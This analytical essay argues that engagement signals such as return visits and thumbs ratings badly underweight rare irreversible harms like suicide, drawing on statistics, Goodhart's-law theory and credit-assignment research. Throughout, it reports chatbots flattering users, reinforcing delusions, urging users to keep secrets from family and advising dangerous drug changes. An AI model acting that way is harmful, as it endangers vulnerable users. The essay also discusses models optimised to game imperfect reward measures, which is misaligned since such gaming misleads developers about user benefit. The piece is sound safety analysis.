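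OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an interest in saying so, but this is true of most lawsuits. Even a verdict for a family would show only that a jury thought ChatGPT had more likely than not contributed in that case. The number of suits doesn't show how many deaths there have been, because it depends on how many families discover the conversations and find a lawyer.

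### Base rates

Suppose a billion people use a chatbot every week and it has no effect on suicide. At 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, slightly above the World Health Organization's worldwide estimate of about 9, roughly 100,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, or about 1,900 a week. Many would have used the chatbot in their last days. Finding ChatGPT on the phone of someone who died by suicide is therefore no evidence that it contributed.

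If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause 1,000 additional deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent the same number. Counting deaths among users could not show which had happened, because changing the assumed base rate from 10 to 9 per 100,000 changes the expected total by 10,000, ten times the chatbot's effect.

Counting deaths only among users who had talked to the chatbot about suicide doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed, because people who raise the subject are already at higher risk than those who don't. Their death rate would probably be higher even if every reply had been ideal, just as hospital wards have high death rates because their patients are already ill.

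The content of a conversation can still be evidence about an individual case. If a chatbot urges someone not to confide in their family and they stay silent, it's reasonable to suspect a connection, as it would be if a friend had given the same advice. I would rate the second premise as likely at most, based on this kind of evidence.

 It supports no estimate of how many deaths chatbots contribute to, or of whether they prevent more than that.

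### Studies that could measure the effect

A randomised trial would give the clearest evidence of what chatbots contribute. Researchers would randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot, as in an A/B test, but would compare how many people in each group attempted suicide, went to hospital or died. Random assignment spreads existing illness evenly across the groups, so a large enough difference in outcomes must come from the chatbot versions.

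A trial would need about 16.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in suicides at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a doubling of the risk would take about 235,000 per group. Suicide attempts are more common, and about 0.6% of American adults reported one in the 2023 survey. At that rate, detecting a 10% rise in attempts would take roughly 275,000 people per group.

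A university could not recruit this many people, but a company that runs A/B tests on a tenth of its traffic could include them. For a chatbot with a billion users, that is 100 million people. However, the companies have no record of what happens to those people afterwards. It would also be unethical to give anyone a version believed to be more dangerous, but a company could introduce a safety improvement to random groups at different times and compare the groups until everyone has it.

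Morrin and colleagues propose a way to get the missing records. Clinicians would report suspected episodes, patients would consent to donate their transcripts, and researchers would link the transcripts to health records of admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They want to move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". They also suggest supervised experiments with different chatbot settings, including how sycophantic the chatbot is and how it ends a risky conversation. They infer from research on psychotherapy and crisis lines that an abrupt refusal may itself do harm.

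Linked records alone would not show whether chatbot use causes harm, because people may turn to a chatbot more as their condition worsens. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely and distressed people may have used it more. Consent is also an obstacle to research on deaths, since the person has to give it while alive or leave the decision to relatives.

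### Medicine, money and relationships

The cause of a medical harm can be easier to trace than the cause of a suicide. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not check what the chatbot had advised. He recovered, so the harm was severe but not irreversible.

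In a suit from October 2026, the parents of a young woman with epilepsy claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). If the parents are right about the schedule, few steps separate ChatGPT's reply from her death, but she might have stopped the drug anyway.

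Some experimental evidence exists on medical advice, but it comes from people judging hypothetical cases rather than their own illnesses. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek care. The chatbots, which were 2024 models, named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when tested alone. People using them did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using their usual sources.

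There is not even a rough estimate of how often users lose money or relationships. OpenAI's closest category is emotional attachment, which covers people who neglect relationships or obligations for the chatbot but does not count marriages or friendships that ended. Bank records do not normally show who recommended a payment, and divorce registers do not list the advice either spouse took. Financial losses and breakups are also far more common than suicide. If 1 in 500 users divorces each year, two million people in a billion users will do so, or about 38,000 a week, and many of them will be better off.

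### Evidence that chatbots help

Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. Thirty of them, about 3%, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken as seriously as those of families who blame a chatbot, and they have similar weaknesses. The survey had no comparison group and could not reach anyone who had died or had given up the app because it made them worse.

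Halting suicidal thoughts does not necessarily prevent a death, because most people who have them do not die by suicide. In the United States in 2023, about 12.8 million adults seriously considered suicide and about 49,000 people died by it, a ratio of roughly 260 to 1. Most of the thirty students would probably have survived without Replika, though sparing someone weeks of suicidal thinking is a large benefit in itself.

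The trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, provides stronger evidence on symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average for those using Therabot, considerably more than for those on the waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk or when Therabot gave an inappropriate reply. We would expect about 0.02 suicides a year in a group of 210 people, so the trial can't show whether Therabot prevents or causes deaths.

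General chatbots have also become safer by some measures. Transluce, an organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 chatbot versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes handled creative writing and role-play about suicide poorly. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether better replies reduce deaths.

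Users may also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before she died, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A reply that leads someone in her position to tell one other person could save their life.

Engagement signals would barely reflect a chatbot's success in helping someone survive a crisis. That person can press thumbs-up or come back the next day, but so can someone who has just received a good recipe, and both count the same. A signal that gives too little weight to rare deaths also gives too little to rare rescues, so a company that relies on it could unknowingly withdraw a version that saves lives.

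## Why an average reward gives rare outcomes little weight

The third premise is that irreversible outcomes get little weight because they are rare and the people who suffer them may leave no reaction. Rarity alone doesn't explain this, since an average weights each outcome in proportion to its probability and size. A loss of 4 million points that strikes one user in a million lowers the average by 4 points per user. Some objectives, such as CVaR (the average over only the worst cases), deliberately give the worst cases more than this proportional share. The claim here is only that engagement signals give rare harms far less than their proportional share.

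Rare disasters may get little weight for three possible reasons. The company may count each disaster as a small loss, the people harmed may send no feedback, or the test may include too few people for extra deaths to stand out from chance. These causes are easy to confuse but call for different remedies.

### A death costs at most 28 points

Suppose a company gives a chatbot one point for each day a user returns, over 28 days. If a user dies on the first day, the chatbot loses at most 28 points, the same maximum as if the user had switched to a rival app. If the user would have returned on only 10 of those days, the loss is 10 points.

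A new version now raises the share of users who return on a given day by 0.1 percentage points, say from 40% to 40.1%. Among a million users, it gains

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 28 = 28,000 points.

At 28 points per death, the new version scores higher unless it causes more than 1,000 deaths. Measuring for a year instead would not change this threshold if the improvement lasted, because the total gain and the points lost per death would both grow thirteenfold.

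To judge how far 28 points falls short, we need a common scale for deaths and visits. Governments use one, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives that as the US health department's central figure for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The transport department's figure is almost the same, $14.2 million in DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. The measure suits chatbots fairly well, since a release also spreads a small risk over many people, but it leaves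 out most of the family's loss when someone dies.

The health department also values an hour of unpaid time at $20.27. If a typical visit saves the user ten minutes, it is worth about $3.38, and a death is as bad as losing about 4.2 million visits. The degree of underweighting can then be written as a ratio:

underweighting factor = cost of the outcome to the user, in points ÷ points the company deducts for it.

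A factor of 1 means the outcome has the right weight. For a death, the factor is 4.2 million ÷ 28, or about 150,000. The department's low and high values give roughly 70,000 and 230,000. The value of a visit is the least certain of these numbers, but even if every visit were worth $100, the factor would be about 5,000.

At the same prices, the new version's 28,000 additional visits are worth about $95,000, which would justify at most a 1 in 150 chance of causing a single death. If the version also raised the suicide rate by a fifth, from the assumed 10 per 100,000 a year to 12, it would cause about 1.5 additional deaths among a million users in 28 days. The company would deduct at most 43 points for these deaths from the gain of 28,000, whereas at 4.2 million points per death it would deduct about 6.4 million.

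The factor differs between harms. Someone who loses $50,000 in savings loses the equivalent of about 14,800 visits. If they abandon the chatbot on the first day, the factor is about 530. If they keep using it as before, the company deducts nothing and the factor has no upper limit. The factor is below 1 for the user who switches to a better app, because the company deducts up to 28 points even though that user has lost nothing.

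Thumbs ratings are even more limited because they have only two values, so a thumbs-down for a wrong baking time counts as much as one for advice that cost someone their savings.

### Missing feedback

The thumbs-down about the savings may also never come. Statisticians call data missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Let Y be how good a conversation was for the user, and let R be 1 if the user rated it and 0 if not. The company wants the average of Y over all conversations but can calculate it only for those with R = 1. The gap between the two averages is

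E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(R, Y) / P(R = 1).

If people rate good and bad conversations equally often, the covariance on the right is zero, and even a small share of ratings is representative. If the covariance is not zero, collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help, because the number of ratings does not appear in the formula.

For everyday faults, the bias makes a chatbot look worse than it is. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system where the share of satisfactory replies was 34% according to user ratings but actually 83%. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about nine and a half times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating.

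If users who suffer irreversible harm respond less often than others, the measured average can show a gain when the true average is a loss. Suppose 99,990 of 100,000 users gain $5 each from a chatbot's advice and the other ten lose $100,000 each. The true average is a loss of about $5 per user. If the ten never respond, the average among respondents is a gain of $5, whether 100 or all 99,990 of the others respond. If the ten respond half as often as everyone else, the expected gains and losses among respondents about cancel out, and the advice appears harmless.

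A user who has died cannot rate a conversation, and one in hospital may not have a phone. A user who still believes a delusion can respond but has no complaint, and so may give a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The study used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 0.048% contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted view of reality, and 0.018% contained signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it.

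In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which the user had adopted false beliefs got a thumbs-up more often than average, while those with actions the user regretted got one less often. Feedback can therefore reflect a harm once the user has recognised it, at least if the user comes back to the conversation. Sharma and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because someone who regrets following the chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

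Developers can also create misleading labels when they score replies that got no reaction. In the Meta project that trained on heart reactions, Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. A reply that preceded a suicide would get the same 0 as the 999 in 1,000 ordinary replies that nobody reacted to.

The standard correction is to give more weight to ratings from people who seldom respond. If one group responds a tenth as often as another, each of its ratings counts ten times as much. This requires knowing the response rates, which can't be calculated from the ratings alone. Suppose 1,000 conversations receive ten thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down. Half the conversations may have been good, with satisfied and dissatisfied users both responding 2% of the time, or 90% may have been good, with dissatisfied users nine times as likely to respond.

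Morandi and Viswanathan tested the correction on a public dataset by simulating users who rate selectively. The plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model given rough outside information about how often people press each button came within 4 to 13 points, but without that information the models were off by 22 to 33. Neither version would help with deaths, because people who have died leave no ratings to weight.

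Return visits differ in this respect. If a company follows everyone who started the test, it records a user who dies as not returning. The record lacks only the reason, so the company can't distinguish that user from one who got bored.

### Counting deaths in an A/B test

Suppose a company did learn of every death. It would still need very large groups, like the trial of suicide risk described earlier. For an outcome with probability p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

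n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size. For a 20% rise from 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, p₁ is 0.00010 and p₂ is 0.00012, so

n ≈ 7.84 × 0.00022 / 0.00002² ≈ 4.3 million people, each followed for a year.

A two-week A/B test covers about a twenty-sixth of a year, so it needs about 112 million users per group to reliably detect a 20% rise in suicides. Whatever the test's length, the group with the old version has to include about 430 suicides before that rise is reliably detectable. The group with the new version would then have about 86 more. A company that relied on such a test would learn of the danger only after those additional people had died.

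Actual tests are much smaller. Han and colleagues measured the change in hearts with a million prompts per group. For the chatbot that gained 28%, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 19% to 37%. The real interval is probably wider, because they treated every prompt as independent even though they had assigned users to the groups and one user can send many prompts. The test could detect the change because about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. By comparison, only about one user in 260,000 would die by suicide in two weeks at the assumed rate.

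Even if each of those million prompts had come from a different person, each group would have about four suicides in two weeks. Chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about three, while a 20% rise would add less than one. A test of this size would detect a doubling of the risk about one time in five, so a company that found no difference in deaths would learn almost nothing about whether the new version is safe.

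Small numbers also limit training. If each of the million replies in Meta's training data had gone to a different user, about four would have gone to someone who died by suicide within the next two weeks. Even if someone had labelled those replies, there would be far too few for a model to learn what such conversations have in common.

Companies can instead count something more common that tends to precede the harm, such as explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show such signs. Detecting a 20% rise in that share would take about 290,000 users per group for one week. But a chatbot could lower the share by making people less willing to confide in it, which might leave them in more danger.

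Measuring the chatbot's replies avoids this problem without waiting for anyone to be harmed. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. Researchers give each history to a chatbot and check whether its next reply shows behaviour linked to these spirals. Current chatbots still showed such behaviour, and several kinds became more common as the conversation got longer. A developer can run this check before release, but it does not measure how many deaths or broken marriages a given rate of bad replies would cause.

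### Whether harmed users leave

A defender of engagement signals can reply that retention already reflects these harms, because people stop using a product that hurts them and warn their friends. OpenAI defends its use of return visits in a similar way.

The objection is right about common harms that users notice. In Meta's data, users whose share of thumbs-down on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the objection.

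Suppose an update gives 1 in 50 users answers they later discover are wrong, and a fifth of those users stop coming back as a result. Monthly retention falls by 0.4 percentage points. If retention starts at 40%, a test with about 235,000 users per group would usually detect this loss, which is four times as large as the 0.1-point gain in the earlier example. Engagement signals are well suited to finding such faults, and a company that ignored these signals would probably serve its users worse.

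The objection fails for rare harms even if every harmed user leaves at once. The limit of 28 points already accounts for their leaving, and a barely noticeable gain in visits can still outweigh 1,000 deaths.

Some people also keep using a chatbot for a long time while the harm is happening. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically, an average of more than 20,000 messages each. The logs show that serious harm can coexist with very high engagement, but not how common such heavy use is among harmed users, because many of the 19 came from a support group and others from widely reported cases. In the scheme above, a user who comes back every day to discuss a delusion earns the chatbot all 28 points. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise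 signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it described such failures as rare.

Reputation is a better argument for the defence, because a single well-publicised death may drive away thousands of users who were never harmed. That risk gives a company a financial reason to prevent deaths, but it hardly affects an A/B test, because people in both groups read the same news. If 1% of each group leaves, the difference between the groups stays the same. The loss is also likely to come after the test has ended. Executives may respond by adding safeguards or overruling a test result, but that protection would come from their decision, not from the engagement signal.

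Retention also misses harm to friends and relatives who never used the chatbot, since they have no account to abandon.

### Errors with heavy tails

Training changes the chatbot to score better on the engagement signal, which is an imperfect measure of benefit to users. Mathematical work on optimising imperfect measures usually writes the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true benefit and X is the error. The result of strong optimisation depends largely on how often X takes extreme values. An error is light-tailed if larger values become rarer at least exponentially fast, as with a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly.

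Developers usually limit the damage from errors with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained chatbot's replies have moved from those of the original model. Training then maximises the average of the measured reward U minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this can fail when the measured reward is heavy-tailed, because some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward while barely differing from the original model and being no more useful.

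The proof moves a little probability onto replies with absurdly high scores. The penalty for diverging from the original model is smaller when the same gain in average reward comes from more extreme scoring errors. Suppose the original model produces a reply scoring above t with probability 1/t³. If training raises the frequency of replies scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, the average reward rises by at least about 10, and the divergence is about 0.15. If training instead raises the frequency of replies scoring above 100,000 to one in 10,000, the average rises by at least as much, but the divergence is only about 0.0024.

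With light tails this does not work, because a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true benefit, relaxing the penalty makes the chatbot more and more useful. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. They warned that future rewards might not be light-tailed and that the independence assumption probably does not hold in practice.

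The theorem does not apply directly to engagement signals. A thumbs-up is worth at most one point and a month of visits at most 28, so no reply can earn an absurdly high score, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. But a bounded reward also underweights extreme harms, because here the true benefit has a heavy tail on the negative side. A reply worth −4 million to a user can lower the reward by at most 28 points, so almost the whole loss becomes error. Kwa and colleagues describe the same problem in a stock-trading program whose rewards are cut off at fixed limits, which removes any incentive to heed huge gains or losses.

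The divergence penalty does little to compensate, because it mainly restrains large changes in common behaviour. If the original chatbot gives fatal advice once in 10 million conversations and training doubles that rate, the divergence rises by only about 0.00000004.

Whether optimisation would cause such a doubling depends on how the error and the true benefit are related. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) discuss a case much like engagement, where the measure has no extreme values and the goal has a long negative tail. They suspect that strongly optimising such a measure could do great damage, but call the discussion somewhat speculative because their main theorems assume independence. They prove that if the error has its heaviest tail where outcomes are worst, selecting more and more strictly on the measure can make the expected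 outcome arbitrarily bad.

They also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest measured score had a true score of only 986, while the best setting had 56,539. The toy model uses invented numbers, but it shows why a good overall correlation is weak evidence that the top-scoring candidate is good.

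Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that benefit and error are independent. When both follow bell curves and the benefit varies more than the error, stronger selection on the measure keeps increasing the benefit, even as the correlation between measure and benefit vanishes among the top candidates. In another example, large errors tend to occur where the benefit is small, and selection drives the benefit towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is lighter. Knowing the tails is therefore not enough to predict what training on thumbs-up will do. We need evidence from actual chatbots to determine whether approval and danger rise together.

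*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare replies more heavily. In the example with scores above 100,000, a Rényi divergence of order 2 raises the penalty term from 0.0024 to about 16. This change gives guarantees against runaway rewards, and in the paper's experiments it kept the measured reward closer to the true one. For the doubled rate of fatal advice, however, the same divergence is only about 0.0000001, so the method addresses errors that inflate the reward but doesn't address harms that barely affect it.

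### What better data would fix

Better data could help most with missing feedback. With linked health records like those Morrin and colleagues propose, researchers would learn about deaths and hospital stays even if no one pressed a feedback button. They could also interview some people after a delusion has passed. Losses to friends and relatives would be harder to find.

More data would only partly solve the lack of statistical power. The largest companies could form groups of nearly the required size, but few developers have that many users. Any company could pool several releases or count dangerous replies instead of deaths. However, an analysis of deaths can't give a warning until people have died.

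More data would not remove the 28-point limit. Even a company that recorded every death would still deduct 28 points for each one until someone decided that the deduction should be larger. That decision is a value judgement that can't be derived from engagement data.

The company also cannot solve the problem by assigning a realistic penalty to each death and keeping its usual tests. With a million users per group and no real difference in safety, the number of suicides in 28 days would typically differ between the groups by about four through chance. At 4.2 million points per death, that difference would amount to about 16 million points, nearly 600 times the 28,000 points at stake in the original comparison, so chance would in effect decide which chatbot the company chose. A realistic penalty is therefore usable only if the company applies it to an estimate of each version's risk, drawn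 from its replies or other evidence, rather than to the few deaths that occur during the test.

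## Why delayed outcomes are hard to trace to a reply

The fourth premise is that longer measurement periods do not make training give these harms enough weight. A suicide or the end of a marriage may come months after the conversations that contributed to it. To learn from such an outcome, a company needs a reward that covers those months. It also has to work out which of the many earlier replies made a difference, a problem known as credit assignment.

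### Return, discount and horizon

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards from one step until the end of an episode. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in the standard form. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the return from that step is

Zₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, up to the last step, T.

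T is the horizon, and nothing after it counts. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each further step by the same proportion. For a chatbot, a step can be one turn, meaning a user's message and the reply to it.

When preference training scores a single reply, the episode ends with that reply, so later events affect the score only if the rater foresees them. Meta's work on AI characters had this short horizon because it kept the earlier conversation fixed and improved only the final reply.

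Suppose a developer extends the horizon and sets γ to 0.99 per turn. An outcome 69 turns later keeps half its weight, but one 1,000 turns later keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Even a penalty of 4.2 million points for a death then shrinks to about 180 points, and after 2,000 turns it is less than a hundredth of a point. Heavy users, such as those in the study of delusional spirals, easily reach that many turns.

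The developer can avoid this by setting γ to 1, but a longer horizon does not by itself add a penalty for the harm. If the only reward is one point per daily visit, a death reduces the total reward only by the points from the lost visits. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, those visits are worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, even over an infinite horizon. Without discounting, 50 years of daily visits are worth about 18,000 points, which is still about 230 times too little.

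### What a longer horizon adds besides the outcome

Even with a suitable penalty and no discounting, the developer has to estimate how much one reply changed the return. A long return includes the chance effects of everything that happens after the reply. Suppose each turn adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, and choosing one reply over another changes the return by 0.1 points. By the same approximation as for A/B tests, detecting the difference takes about 1,600 conversations per reply if the return covers one turn, and about 1.6 million if it covers 1,000 turns.

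*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analyses how delay affects the two standard ways of estimating returns. Monte Carlo methods average the complete returns after episodes end, so their estimates are affected by all the noise in those returns. Temporal-difference methods adjust the estimate for each step towards the estimate for the next one. This reduces the noise, but a late outcome is slow to affect the estimates for earlier steps, and the number of updates needed to correct them can grow exponentially with the delay.

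The noise matters more because the outcome depends only weakly on the reply. Most causes of a suicide or a divorce lie outside the chat, and the company has no record of them. Pignatelli and colleagues call a problem information-sparse if knowing the action hardly changes the probabilities of the possible returns, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose a chatbot picks at random between two replies, one of which doubles the user's risk of suicide over the next year from 10 to 20 per 100,000. By this measure, a year of follow-up provides about 1/600 as much information per user as a thumbs-up button that users press 60% of the time after one reply and 50% of the time after the other. Few single replies could change the risk that much.

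When the data give little evidence about which action caused an outcome, the algorithm's built-in assumptions matter more. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, most methods treat recent actions as more likely causes. Applied to a suicide, such a method would mainly penalise the last replies, which may have urged the user to call a crisis line. A reply from two months earlier that persuaded the user to stop seeing a therapist would receive almost no penalty.

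Sometimes no single reply is responsible for an outcome. A user may lose trust in their doctor over the course of 300 replies that are each slightly too agreeable, and changing any one of them would have made no difference. The survey describes a related difficulty called dilution of credit, in which many different histories lead to the same result without any decisive step.

A company can compare whole versions of a chatbot in an A/B test with long follow-up, without tracing the outcome to a reply. But the test needs millions of users per group, and it identifies a dangerous version without showing which replies to change.

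### Return redistribution

RUDDER moves the reward closer to the actions that led to it. A neural network processes a finished episode and predicts the final return after every step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes that step's reward. Any difference between the last prediction and the actual return is added at the end of the episode, so the total reward stays the same. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that this doesn't change the best policy.

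Suppose the return is −100 if a user loses their savings and 0 otherwise. Early in the conversation, the network predicts −1. The chatbot then recommends borrowing money to invest in a friend's business, and the prediction falls to −30. It stays there through 100 turns about recipes, until the user reports that the money is gone. The reply about borrowing receives −29, the replies about recipes receive 0, and the remaining −70 comes when the user reports the loss. The chatbot can now learn from the reply about borrowing without waiting for the loss.

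RUDDER worked well on tasks built to have long delays. In one, an agent could run away from a time bomb for small immediate rewards, or first try to defuse it. Trying to defuse it brought a reward of 1,000 half the time, but only at the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that RUDDER learned this task faster than every other method they tried. Adding it to a standard algorithm raised final scores in 29 of 52 Atari games and lowered them in 23. The gains were clearest in games where rewards came late.

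All this requires the network to have seen the outcome often enough to predict it. An agent that reaches the bomb gets the large reward in half its attempts, but a million chatbot replies would include only a handful that preceded a suicide. RUDDER stores surprising episodes and trains on them more often, but this adds no new examples. The network also has trouble with very long sequences, and it can assign rewards to steps that had no effect.

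The prediction may fall during a conversation because of something the user wrote, such as that they had lost their job. The drop is the same for every possible reply to that message, so in theory it does no harm. But to compare the replies in practice, the developer needs data from many users who sent similar messages and got different replies.

Later methods mostly change how they divide the return among steps. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share and another that fits the shares using random parts of the episode. With equal shares, each of 1,000 replies before a death would get a thousandth of the blame. Pignatelli and colleagues also describe a way to separate an action's effect from luck, using information about later events that the action did not influence. Being made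 redundant might be such an event for a chatbot user, but the chatbot's developer would have to know that it had happened and that the chatbot's advice had not contributed to it.

### Learning from rare events

If the difficulty is a lack of examples, a simulator can produce more. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) studies cases such as a failing network link or a gust of wind that tips over a robot. Its algorithm raises the event's probability in simulation from the true value, ε, to a higher one, ε̂, and corrects for this by weighting each simulated event by ε/ε̂ and each ordinary step by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂). If the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the simulator raises it to 1 in 10, each event gets a weight of 0.001. In 1,000 simulated steps there are about 100 events with a combined weight of 0.1, which is the average number of events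 in 1,000 real steps.

The algorithm also chooses ε̂, simulating the event in proportion to its contribution to the total value, so severity counts as well as frequency. In the 28-day example, a user who returns on 40% of days earns the chatbot 11.2 points. At a suicide rate of 10 per 100,000 a year and 4.2 million points per death, the expected loss over those 28 days is about 32 points. If we treat the 28 days as a single step, about three-quarters of the algorithm's simulated cases would be deaths.

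This is possible because the developer has a simulator with an adjustable event rate, knows the true rate, and can assume that the event doesn't depend on what the agent does. That assumption is reasonable for a gust of wind, but for a chatbot it rules out in advance that a reply could make a suicide more or less likely, which is what the developer wants to find out.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. A method by Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) learns which rare conditions to simulate while it improves the policy. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) estimate how often a system fails over a long sequence of steps, using a method that learns in each state how to steer the simulation towards failure. *FIRE* (2022) applies the original idea to failures in edge computing, where programs run on servers close to the user. All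 three still need a simulator, or at least a model of how failures happen.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* gives a more encouraging theoretical result about real data, showing that a temporal-difference method can estimate very small probabilities far more efficiently than Monte Carlo averaging. Intuitively, it can combine estimates of more common steps. If 1 in 100 users reaches a warning stage and 1 in 100 of those is later harmed, estimating each share takes far fewer users than counting the 1 in 10,000 directly. The proof is for Markov chains, in which the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. For a chatbot, this would mean that two users at the same warning stage face the same risk, whatever the chatbot wrote to them before.

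### Surrogates and the condition they need

Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measurement that stands in for an outcome that takes too long to observe, such as cholesterol for heart disease. The surrogate index, developed by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues, combines several surrogates. Analysts use historical data to model how these measurements predict the later outcome. They then run a short experiment, predict the outcome for each participant and compare the group averages.

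*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The experiment assigns people to versions without bias, and the link between early and later measurements is the same in the historical data as in the experiment. The third assumption, surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early measurements S and background X, the version A they received gives no further information about the outcome Y:

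P(Y | S, X, A) = P(Y | S, X).

The early measurements must therefore carry the whole effect of the version on the outcome. A reply that raises both satisfaction and risk violates this. Suppose that in the historical data, 8 in 100,000 satisfied users and 12 in 100,000 dissatisfied users die by suicide each year. Half the users are satisfied, so the overall rate is 10. A more flattering version raises the satisfied share to 60%, and the index predicts a rate of

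0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 12 = 9.6 per 100,000.

But if the flattery also raises the risk by half among both satisfied and dissatisfied users, the true rate is 14.4, so deaths rise by 44% while the index predicts a 4% fall.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) discusses a similar reversal, the surrogate paradox, in which engagement rises while long-term retention falls. This can happen even if the whole long-term effect passes through what was measured early, because something unobserved may influence both early and later behaviour. For example, people with stable lives may be easier to satisfy and also less likely to come to harm. Both papers propose corrections for hidden causes like this. In the flattery example, however, the problem is an effect that does not pass through satisfaction.

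The surrogate index can work well for outcomes that build up gradually. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index's estimates with actual revenue, which the researchers then waited 18 months to observe. After the first month, the two were indistinguishable. A policy optimised directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy. These results may not carry over to deaths, because satisfaction is not part of a death in the way that early revenue is part of later revenue.

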